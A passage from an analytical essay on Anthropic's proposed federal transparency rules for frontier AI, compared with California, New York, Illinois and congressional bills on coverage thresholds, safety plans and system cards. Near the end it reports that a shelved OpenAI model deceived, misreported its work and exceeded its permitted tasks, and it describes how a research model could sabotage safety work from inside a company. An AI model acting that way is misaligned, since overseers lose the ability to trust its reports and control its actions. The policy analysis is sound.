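- A software company earns $2 billion from AI products and spends $600 million on AI R&D. Its largest model took 5×10²⁵ FLOP.
- A start-up earns $20 million and spends $30 million on AI R&D. It distilled its model from a stronger one, using 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A retail group earns $40 billion, of which $80 million comes from AI, and spends $400 million on AI R&D. Its largest model took 2×10²⁶ FLOP.

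| Company | July 2025 example cutoffs | June 2026 test | SB 53, amended RAISE and SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | Over the spending cutoff | Covered | Frontier developer, but not large | Large |
| Software company | Over the revenue cutoff | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up with a distilled model | Exempt | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
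| Retail group | Over the revenue cutoff | Not covered | Large | Large |

The July 2025 column shows only which companies are too big for the small-company exemption. Whether the software company's model would count as a frontier model depends on the computing threshold, which Anthropic did not specify. The model would count if the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP but not if it were 10²⁶.

The software company is the clearest case for Anthropic's lower computing threshold. It is wealthy and has a large model, but the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not cover it because the model was trained with 5×10²⁵ operations, half their threshold. If its engineers used efficient methods, the model might be as capable as one trained with several times more computing.

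The research laboratory's duties depend on whether a law counts spending or only revenue. Its spending brings it under the June 2026 test, and with $150 million of revenue and $3.6 billion of spending over three years, it would also count as large under the FRONTIER Act. The state laws count only revenue, so the laboratory would have just the lighter duties of a small frontier developer, even though it trained the largest model of the four.

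The June 2026 test, by contrast, would not cover the retail group, which Anthropic may not have intended. The group's model used twenty times the test's computing threshold, but its AI income and AI R&D spending are both too low. California, New York and Illinois would treat the group as large because of the revenue from its shops. The FRONTIER Act would also cover it, because it spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years.

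### How "and" and "or" change the result

Anthropic's June 2026 test covers a company that meets the computing threshold and either the revenue or the R&D spending threshold. If it required all three, it would exclude both the research laboratory, which earns too little, and the software company, which spends too little on R&D.

The FRONTIER Act joins its revenue and spending tests for large developers with "and", but softens the effect by setting the revenue line very low. Even so, a laboratory with no sales would stay below that line after spending $20 billion. The result can also depend on timing. If the hypothetical laboratory had earned its $50 million in its first year of sales, its 36-month total would be exactly $50 million, and it would not count as large because the total must exceed that amount. With "or", any frontier developer that had earned over $50 million in three years would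 count as large, however little it spent. Congress could avoid both results by using spending alone.

The same choice arises with computing power and computing cost. To cover a model, an early RAISE bill on the New York State Senate website required more than 10²⁶ operations and a computing cost above $100 million. For 10²⁶ operations, $100 million works out to $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. Once the price fell below that, a developer could train a model with just over 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million, and the law would not cover it even though it was no less capable.

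One bill before the Illinois General Assembly joined the same two conditions with "or", so a model that met either would count. It was meant to protect developers from some liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and met other requirements. The wider definition would therefore have extended both the protection and its requirements to more companies.

### The charge that the rules protect large firms

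Some critics have described the 2025 cutoffs as regulatory capture. Winsome Marketing, a marketing company's blog, wrote that the cutoffs created "a regulatory moat" around the few companies already building the most powerful systems, and called the framework good policy that was also good business for Anthropic.

The cutoffs themselves seem unlikely to create a moat, which keeps competitors out by making it expensive to enter the market. A licence fee or a costly test for every new model would do that, but Anthropic's cutoffs put the cost on companies already in the market, including Anthropic, and exempt new entrants. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic defended the same kind of exemption on the ground that start-ups were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The Next Web said the June 2026 version of the proposal would apply directly to Anthropic's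 own business.

The lobbying over SB 53 is also weak evidence against the charge. A California Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, along with civil society, labour and AI safety groups. It lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, among the opponents. If the law had given large technology companies an obvious advantage, their associations would have had reason to welcome it. The evidence is weak because such associations also have small members.

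A narrower version of the charge is more convincing. Compliance costs do not grow in proportion to revenue, so they take the largest share from a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 5% of revenue at the $100 million threshold Anthropic gave as an example in 2025, 1% at $500 million, and 0.01% at $50 billion. The cost might matter to a growing rival of the largest developers, which would hardly notice it. Anthropic already publishes most of what the 2025 proposal asked for, so its own extra cost would be even lower.

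Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million greatly reduced this problem, and the FRONTIER Act reduces it further by adding duties in stages. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model, large developers would also need a safety framework and an annual audit, and only very large ones would have to retain an outside body for ongoing assessment. Under the June 2026 test, by contrast, a company takes on all the duties at once when it crosses a single threshold.

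### Dangerous models below the line

The more serious objection to the exemption is that a small company could have a dangerous model. Governor Newsom raised a similar objection to SB 1047. Anthropic defends the exemption by arguing that small companies are unlikely to build powerful models. That holds while strong models need enormous training runs, but becomes less true as the cost of matching them falls.

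Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is the most direct way for the developer of a capable model to remain exempt. The hypothetical start-up in the table isn't covered under any of the tests, although its model might be nearly as good at some dangerous task as the one it copied. SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses to modify an earlier model, but it doesn't mention the computing used to train a different model whose answers the developer trained on.

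New York tried to close this gap. Its early bill treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The version that Hochul signed in December 2025 counted a distilled model only if its computing had cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. That version would still have missed the start-up, because a developer counted as large only if it had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The clause would have stopped large developers from avoiding the law by distilling their own models, but the March 2026 amendments removed it.

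Anthropic's June 2026 framework treats distillation only as an attack on covered developers, who would report it to the government and to one another. A company that copied a model this way would have no duties under the framework unless it met the size test itself. Otherwise, it would be subject only to ordinary criminal law and any action the copied developer took.

It is less clear whether the rules would cover companies that modify an existing model. Cooley advises any company that fine-tunes or retrains a frontier model to check whether the law applies to it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a start-up adjusting someone else's open model would not have to count the computing power the original developer used. But both laws count the original training run towards the size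 of the model, and a court could give that more weight.

A law could close these gaps by covering models based on what they can do, and the June framework says that a capability threshold may make sense over time as dangerous models need less FLOP. But the small companies that the exemption is meant to spare would then have to pay to show that their models fall below the threshold. Quick tests of the kind Anthropic suggested in October 2024 might be cheap enough. In biology, however, high test scores have so far been a poor guide to how much a model helps a novice, so the threshold would be hard to set.

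The rules could also cover companies that sell computing. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would have applied to computing providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers. A cloud company can see a customer starting a very large training run, even if the customer has no revenue. It would be much less likely to notice a customer training a distilled copy, which might need a hundredth of the computing.

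The exemption is also easier to defend for some duties than for others. A small company may not be able to afford an annual audit, but it can write a few pages on how it tested a model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all require a basic report from every frontier developer, for this or a similar reason. Anthropic's June 2026 test has no such lower tier, so in this respect Anthropic asked for less than California already required. A developer with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in AI R&D would not have to publish anything under Anthropic's test.

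Which developers are covered could change over time, depending on who can revise the criteria. Anthropic's June framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. According to the California Legislature, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

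A FLOP threshold may need to rise as cheaper chips take many ordinary models past 10²⁶, or fall as better training methods allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary must consider advances in both hardware and algorithms, and aim for thresholds that include every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk. But the bill would not let the Under Secretary lower the threshold, even after concluding that a model trained below 10²⁶ was dangerous. Congress would have to pass another law.

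## The secure development framework: a safety plan made public

Every developer above the size thresholds would have to write a safety plan, follow it and post it online. Anthropic called this plan a secure development framework and described its contents in the two-page legal outline that accompanied the July 2025 announcement. *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (thehorseman, 2025), a newsletter summary from the following week, called the proposal "very light on detail" and noted that Anthropic had designed it that way.

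### Writing and posting the plan

Anthropic's outline would require a developer to have its plan in place before deploying a model. The plan would have to explain how the company assesses and reduces "unreasonable" catastrophic risks. Anthropic did not define "unreasonable" or say who would decide which risks qualify, so each developer would judge for itself how much risk from its models was reasonable.

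The plan would have to name the models it applies to and describe the standards, tests and safeguards the developer uses. It would also explain how the developer can change the plan, name a corporate officer responsible for it, and describe how employees can raise concerns without retaliation. Before deploying a frontier model, the developer would separately confirm that it had put the plan into practice. It would keep copies of the plan and its updates for at least five years.

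The developer would post the plan on a public website that it owns and maintains. Anthropic asked for the plan "currently" in use, not for earlier ones, and did not propose a government register. Old copies would stay in the company's files, so outsiders could see what had changed only if they had saved the previous text. Anthropic posts all the main versions of its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), several of them with the changes marked, but its proposal would not require other developers to do the same.

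Some parts of a plan are dangerous to publish. An exact account of what a model's filters look for, for example, would help people get past them. The 2025 outline therefore let developers redact anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security. They could also redact trade secrets and confidential business information, though "confidential business information" could cover almost any detail a company had not already released. Developers would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction.

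In June 2026 Anthropic dropped that broad category, added national security and compliance with other laws as grounds for redaction, and said developers should redact only what was necessary. But developers would only have to note the nature of a redaction and would no longer have to justify it. California's SB 53 requires both, according to Pandectes, a compliance software vendor.

Neither proposal has a test for when a plan is too heavily redacted to be useful. Anthropic has such a test for its own risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a report is "significantly redacted" if the missing material would matter to a reasonable outside safety researcher and a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. A law could apply the same test to plans.

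### The risks a plan must cover

The July 2025 announcement named two groups of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and harm from misaligned autonomy, in which a model acts on its own against the intentions of its developers and users. Anthropic wrote that the risks "must include" these two, which leaves room for others, but in the legal outline it defined catastrophic risks as only these two. Neither text mentioned cyberattacks, although the October 2024 post had treated them as one of the two main kinds of misuse.

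As a result, whether a plan had to deal with hacking would depend on who started it. A break-in that a model carried out against its developer's wishes would count as misaligned autonomy if it did significant harm, but one that people told it to carry out would not. The definition would have excluded the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported four months later, in which human hackers directed Claude Code.

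Anthropic did not explain the omission, but its own policy at the time had a similar gap. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an ability that needed investigation, with no threshold or required safeguards. It suggested that stricter protection might prove unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities. Anthropic may have been reluctant to ask Congress for a rule it had not yet adopted itself.

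In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53. It covers cyber offence as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. In the post announcing the framework, Anthropic restated its federal proposal, which again left out cyberattacks.

The June 2026 framework names four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and automated research. Anthropic chose them because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and frontier models could plausibly cause it soon. It included automated research because that could speed up or worsen the other three. The list no longer includes chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the federal plan would cover fewer types of weapons than the one Anthropic already publishes for California.

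| Document | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control or misaligned autonomy | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP version 2.2, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Under investigation, no threshold | Considered under automated research | Yes |
| 2025 transparency framework, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | No | Yes | No |
| Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | Not named in Anthropic's summary |
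| RSP version 3.0, February 2026 | Chemical, biological | No | Sabotage by AI systems | Yes |
| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Biological | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In February 2026 Anthropic removed cyber operations from its voluntary policy, and in June it asked for a law that covered them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, noted that Anthropic had given no reason for removing cyber, radiological and nuclear risks, and suggested that the company might think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, Anthropic changed its view of cyber risks within four months, possibly because of Claude Mythos Preview's test results in April.

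A legal list appears to have some effect, since Anthropic's compliance plan covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, while its voluntary policy since February 2026 covers neither. But a list can also leave something out, as the July 2025 one did, and Congress would be slow to correct it. In June 2026, Anthropic responded that it expected the list to change and suggested that a government agency could keep the detailed guidance current.

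The October 2026 draft bill would allow a model to be blocked over a shorter list of dangers, which CNA reports are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models evading their developers' controls. The list omits automated research, which fits Anthropic's view that such research makes other dangers worse. Business Today reports that the draft would also require developers to establish safety frameworks, but the article does not describe their contents.

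### Whether a law would stop developers from backing out

Anthropic's main argument for a legal duty was that it would keep companies from withdrawing their disclosures. Amodei had said in June 2025 that companies might have less incentive to disclose as their models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

The claim is correct if read literally, since a developer that took its plan off its website would be breaking the law, but it does not extend to the promises in the plan. Under Anthropic's outline, each developer would have to describe its process for changing the plan. The outline does not specify that process or forbid changes that weaken the plan.

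Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP on 24 February 2026 showed how much a published plan can change. Under the previous version, if the company could not give a model the required protections, it could use temporary measures that offered the same assurance. If those also failed, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the strictest of these steps only rarely.

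A footnote allowed an exception to the promise. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened the exception in the policy's second version.

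Anthropic's new policy drops the general promise and commits the company to delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. A model counts as highly capable only if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

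Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It also dropped the threshold based on whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to rule out that its models had crossed it. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Its regular risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

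### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's central argument was that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do together. If one paused while the others continued, it wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

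In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic added that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous results persuade few people. Federal policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the highest safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

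In the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more favourably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought it better for a company to be open about what it would not do than to make promises it would break. They also thought the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have been very expensive.

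Their defence persuasively explains why one company gave up a burdensome promise, but it also weakens the case for a law that only requires publication. If competition makes a promise impossible to keep, the remedy is a rule that binds the competitors too. A duty to publish leaves each company free to promise as little as it likes. Williams and Freund made a similar point, writing that by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for stronger regulation. Anthropic did ask for more in its proposal four months later.

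California's SB 53 had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The law did not prevent the change because Anthropic had named a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as its plan for legal purposes and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. A duty to publish a plan applies to the document the developer submits, so a developer can keep its strongest promises in another one.

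SB 53, the California law, could have done little more if the promise to pause had been in the legal plan. It lets a developer change its framework but requires it to publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days, according to Pandectes. Anthropic had published its reasons on the same day without being asked. Its federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 are weaker than SB 53 on this point because they do not require a developer to give reasons for a change.

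If Congress forbade developers from weakening their plans, the rule would probably backfire. Companies would make very few promises if they could never take one back, so their first published plans would be minimal. The rule would also have held Anthropic to some commitments that it had good reasons to abandon.

### Rules that go out of date

Anthropic opposed detailed legal standards because the science of testing models changes quickly. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, linked this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage.

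Anthropic's experience with its own policy supports this. The first RSP required a round of tests every three months and told staff how much computing to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. According to the policy's change log, the company removed both rules in October 2024, about a year after writing them. The three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving their tests, and new research could make the specified methods obsolete. In 2026 Anthropic also dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models, calling them "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about a model's risk and let the developer decide how to argue it.

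All of these were rules about method, and a statute containing them would have been out of date before most developers had learned to comply with it. But Anthropic dropped its promise not to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards mainly because rivals might not follow the same rule, and better science would not have made that promise obsolete. The concern that rules become outdated is therefore a strong argument against a law that prescribes particular tests, but a much weaker one against a law that sets the result a developer must achieve.

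Frequent revision can also hide small reductions in protection. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard covered theft by fewer kinds of insider. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but few readers would notice such a change without a marked-up copy.

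Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, and they did not all change the policy in the same direction. One allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, to request external review of Anthropic's risk reports. Another stated that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, but did not require it to do so.

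### A weak plan that complies

Anthropic itself warned in October 2024 that companies could publish very weak plans, and its 2025 outline did not solve the problem. A developer's plan could be to give each new model a short quiz on weapons and another on autonomous behaviour, and to ask the head of product to look at any score above 95%. The plan could also let the chief executive change it at any time. If it named the models, a responsible officer and a channel for whistleblowers, it would meet every requirement in the outline for what a plan must contain.

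The October 2024 post proposed several remedies. The simplest was to specify what every plan must contain, which the 2025 and 2026 proposals both do.

| Subject | July 2025 outline | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Name those the plan applies to | Same |
| Assessing and reducing risk | Standards, tests and safeguards | Same, for each of the four risks |
| Decisions on development and release | Not listed | Explain how the developer makes them |
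| Thresholds that trigger safeguards | Not listed | Not listed |
| Changes to the plan | Describe the process | Same |
| Responsible officer | Name one | Same |
| Security | Not listed | General description of the security programme |
| Whistleblowers | Describe the process and protections in the plan | Separate legal duty |
| Old versions | Keep for five years | Not listed |
| Confirming compliance | Before deployment | Every year, to a government agency |

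The 2026 version asks somewhat more of developers, who would have to address each of four named risks and explain how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The developer with the two quizzes would need to add quizzes on hacking and automated research, and a paragraph on security. Its plan would still comply, but an independent evaluator would examine its models and could publicly criticise its account of their risks.

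Neither proposal requires thresholds, which are the central feature of Anthropic's own policy. A reader can hold a developer to a threshold much more easily than to a description of its tests. In 2024 Anthropic wanted the published plans to describe the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires this. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. An example framework by METR (2025), based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also includes a step on accepting risk.

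Even when a plan includes thresholds, minimum content requirements ensure only that it addresses a subject, not that it does so well. For example, the quiz developer's threshold of 95% could be far too high.

A reasonableness standard would deal with quality directly, because a regulator or court could decide that no reasonable developer would rely on a quiz. Anthropic's 2025 outline used the word "unreasonable" to describe the risks that a plan must discuss, but did not require the plan itself to be reasonable. In 2026, Anthropic left the word out of the main duty. SB 1047 would have required "reasonable care", and companies disliked not knowing in advance what a court would accept. Courts would also have few earlier cases to guide them, though they have applied similar standards to other new technologies.

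Comparing companies avoids the need to define good practice in the abstract. If most developers run long expert trials and one uses a quiz, the difference is easy to see. Publishing the frameworks makes these comparisons possible, and Anthropic argued in 2025 that it would help the public distinguish responsible developers from irresponsible ones. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, so there is already a lot to compare.

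The risk is that all the plans become weaker together. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to reduce their own commitments, and comparing plans would then set a lower standard each year. As a small safeguard, Anthropic promises in its new policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if the cost is similar, but it will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

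Public criticism by itself seems a weak remedy. The February rewrite attracted plenty of it, but the revisions Anthropic logged over the next three months did not restore the promise to pause. Minimum content requirements are the easiest remedy to write into a statute, and they would work better if they included thresholds. Someone outside the company would still need to judge when a threshold was absurd.

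### What "follow" adds to "publish"

In the July 2025 announcement, Anthropic said developers should have a plan, disclose it and certify their compliance. The legal outline was stricter and required them to "develop and follow" the plan. The June 2026 version reads "develop, publish, and follow". SB 53 similarly requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with their frameworks.

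Requiring developers to follow their plans, as well as publish them, matters when a company admits it fell short. Suppose a plan promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, and the developer allows two. If the law requires only publication, the developer has not violated it unless it claims to have kept its promise. If the law also requires the developer to follow the plan, cutting the testing short is a violation even if the developer admits it immediately.

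The consequences are less clear. The 2025 outline allowed the attorney general to seek penalties for "material violations", which could include the missing weeks. In 2026 Anthropic listed penalties for misrepresentation and for failing to conduct required evaluations, publish a framework or report an incident, but not for failing to follow the framework. The developer in the example might therefore break the law without facing a fine, unless the outside testing counted as a required evaluation.

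A duty to follow the plan also gives companies a reason to write it vaguely. A company that writes "We will allow four weeks of outside testing" risks liability, while one that writes "we expect to seek outside input where appropriate" faces almost no risk. Anthropic's own wording became vaguer without any legal pressure. In 2025 it wrote that it would pause training, and in 2026 it wrote that it expected to meet several of its recommendations but could not guarantee it. It says explicitly that its new public safety goals are not hard commitments. A legal duty to follow the plan would work best if the law also set minimum contents for the plan, including specific promises.

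A developer can also avoid a violation by changing the plan first. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The change was probably sensible, but a developer with worse motives could do the same, cutting a four-week requirement to two weeks the day before a release. SB 53 would require it to explain the change within 30 days, by which time the model could already be in use. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, large developers must also review and update their frameworks at least once a year, so outsiders may not easily spot a change made for convenience among the regular ones. A law could require notice before a change takes effect, or hold a developer to the old plan for any model it had already begun to test, but Anthropic has proposed neither.

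## The system card published at release

Alongside the safety plan, Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would require developers to write a system card for each model, summarising their tests, the results and the safeguards the model needed. Developers would publish the card "at deployment" and update it if they substantially revised the model. They could redact information that might endanger the public or weaken the model's safety and security.

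The announcement did not define "deployment". The word could mean the day a company first lets the public try a model, the day it drops the "preview" label, or the day its own staff start using the model. Three releases from early 2025, a few months before the proposal, show how much the choice matters.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) listed three sets of voluntary promises that covered such disclosures, which Google had made to the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report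 was "forthcoming". Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April.

If deployment means public access, Google would have been in breach of Anthropic's wording for about three weeks. Google could have disputed this because it called the release a preview and planned to publish its detailed technical report after the 2.5 models became generally available. A footnote on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page likewise describes Gemini 2.0 Pro as "released as an experimental model only". If a statute let companies rely on such labels, a company could postpone its card for as long as it kept the label.

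In an open letter in August 2025, sixty British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. Congress could settle the matter by putting the letter's definition into the statute.

The law would have changed the timing of Google's card more than its content. Google said it had finished the pre-release tests, so it would have had to write them up sooner or delay the model. One expert on AI governance called the six-page card "meager", and the lawmakers complained that it lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations. Anthropic's wording calls for a summary and does not mention outside evaluators, so the card might well have complied. Meta's similarly brief card for Llama 4 might have too.

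OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is a harder case because OpenAI decided not to publish a card. According to Nolan, the company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI was large enough for Anthropic's proposal to cover it, so whether GPT-4.1 needed a card would depend on how the law defined a frontier model. If the definition used computing power alone, a model above the threshold would need a card even if a stronger one existed. If it also considered benchmark performance, OpenAI's argument might succeed. Anthropic left the thresholds open, so it is unclear whether releasing GPT-4.1 without a card would have broken the rule.

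SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems. Readers would normally compare its result with the developer's own, but OpenAI had not published a safety report for the model.

The clearest breach would have been OpenAI's release of Deep Research, a research tool, earlier in 2025. Nolan and Kahn reported that OpenAI published the tool's system card weeks after the first release. OpenAI could hardly have argued that the product did not need a card, since it had written one.

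These cases also show a weakness in the duty to update. Google said it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, worried that Google might therefore publish no separate results for versions retrained for coding or cybersecurity. He pointed out that such versions can behave very differently from the original. Anthropic's July wording would address this only if such retraining counted as a substantial revision.

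Even a system card published on time comes out on the same day as the model, so outsiders can criticise the decision to release it only afterwards, though they may influence the next one.

### Models used only inside the company

A duty that begins at release does not apply to a model used only by the developer's staff, and such use is routine. OpenAI wrote that it had rolled out GPT-6 Astra internally "weeks before launch". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day of launch, so employees used the model for weeks before it had a public card.

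This was also OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore tightened its internal controls. It isolated the model more strictly, monitored everything it did, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend, before staff could use it. The card's section on internal use takes up less than a page. The assessment of dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

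OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

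Neither of Anthropic's proposals would have required a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI did not deploy it. The public knows about the results because OpenAI chose to discuss them with the *Wall Street Journal*. Under a rule tied to release, a company could have shelved the model or kept using it internally without disclosing anything.

This gap has a reasonable defence. OpenAI tested a model, disliked the results and held it back, which is what a safety process should achieve. If every abandoned model needed a public report, companies might run fewer tests on early versions. Competitors could also learn from a report how far a company had got, and thieves could learn which weights were worth stealing. And "internal deployment" is hard to define, since a few researchers trying out a half-trained model is different from a whole company relying on a finished one.

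But some of the most serious risks do not depend on release. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it described how a model that helps with research could cause harm from inside the company by altering test results, generating unsuitable training data, or misleading researchers about their experiments. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the passage. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate damage, yet compromise the safety measures for later models. A research agent might also get hold of credentials or model weights. A card published at release would describe these dangers only after the company had been exposed to them.

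### The June 2026 revision

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework narrows the duty to publish system cards and adds another document to cover internal use. In its introduction to the rules, Anthropic says a card is due whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds a major new capability. But the detailed provision requires a card only when the developer deploys a model for "general access" and the model either is materially more capable, in one of the four listed risk categories, than any covered model the developer has already deployed, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability.

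The comparison with earlier models spares developers a lot of paperwork. In October 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for updated versions of two existing models, and covered another model in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If none of these models was more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra and their safeguards were as good, Anthropic's rule would not have required either document. It would probably have required a card for a version retrained for hacking, which addresses part of Bankston's concern.

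The developer would decide what counts as "materially" more capable, though, and small improvements could add up. Suppose a company treats any gain below 10% on its hacking tests as immaterial, and each new model scores 8% higher than the last. After five releases, the newest model would score about 47% higher than the original, and the company would not have published a card for any of the five. Anthropic's policy avoided this in 2025 by comparing each model with the last one it had tested in depth. A law could similarly compare each model with the last one that had a card.

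The "general access" limit in the June wording creates another gap, because a developer could argue that it owed no card during a limited release. Under the July 2025 wording, selling a model to businesses would probably have counted as deployment. GPT-6 Astra first went only to businesses, so that they could fix vulnerabilities, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. The limit also weakens the condition about safeguards. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small group of approved users, and such a version could have materially weaker safeguards without being open to the general public.

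The framework's risk reports would fill some of these gaps. At least every six months, a developer would publish an overall assessment of the four risks from its models, covering every model it offers to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" model it deploys internally. The report would describe the threats the developer is tracking, how its models' abilities relate to each threat, and the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic thought faster progress might call for more frequent reports.

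If a company began using a model internally the day after publishing a report, the model could go unmentioned for six months, which is a long time compared with the life of a frontier model. GPT-6 Astra was used internally for only weeks before its launch, so its public card could easily have come out before the next report. The reports would be most useful when a company keeps a powerful model to itself for a long time.

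A company could also dispute whether a model was "substantially riskier". OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for release, which sounds like a small shortfall. But a model that misreports its work and exceeds its permissions is a greater problem for a company that gives it access to internal systems.

| Case | July 2025 wording | June 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
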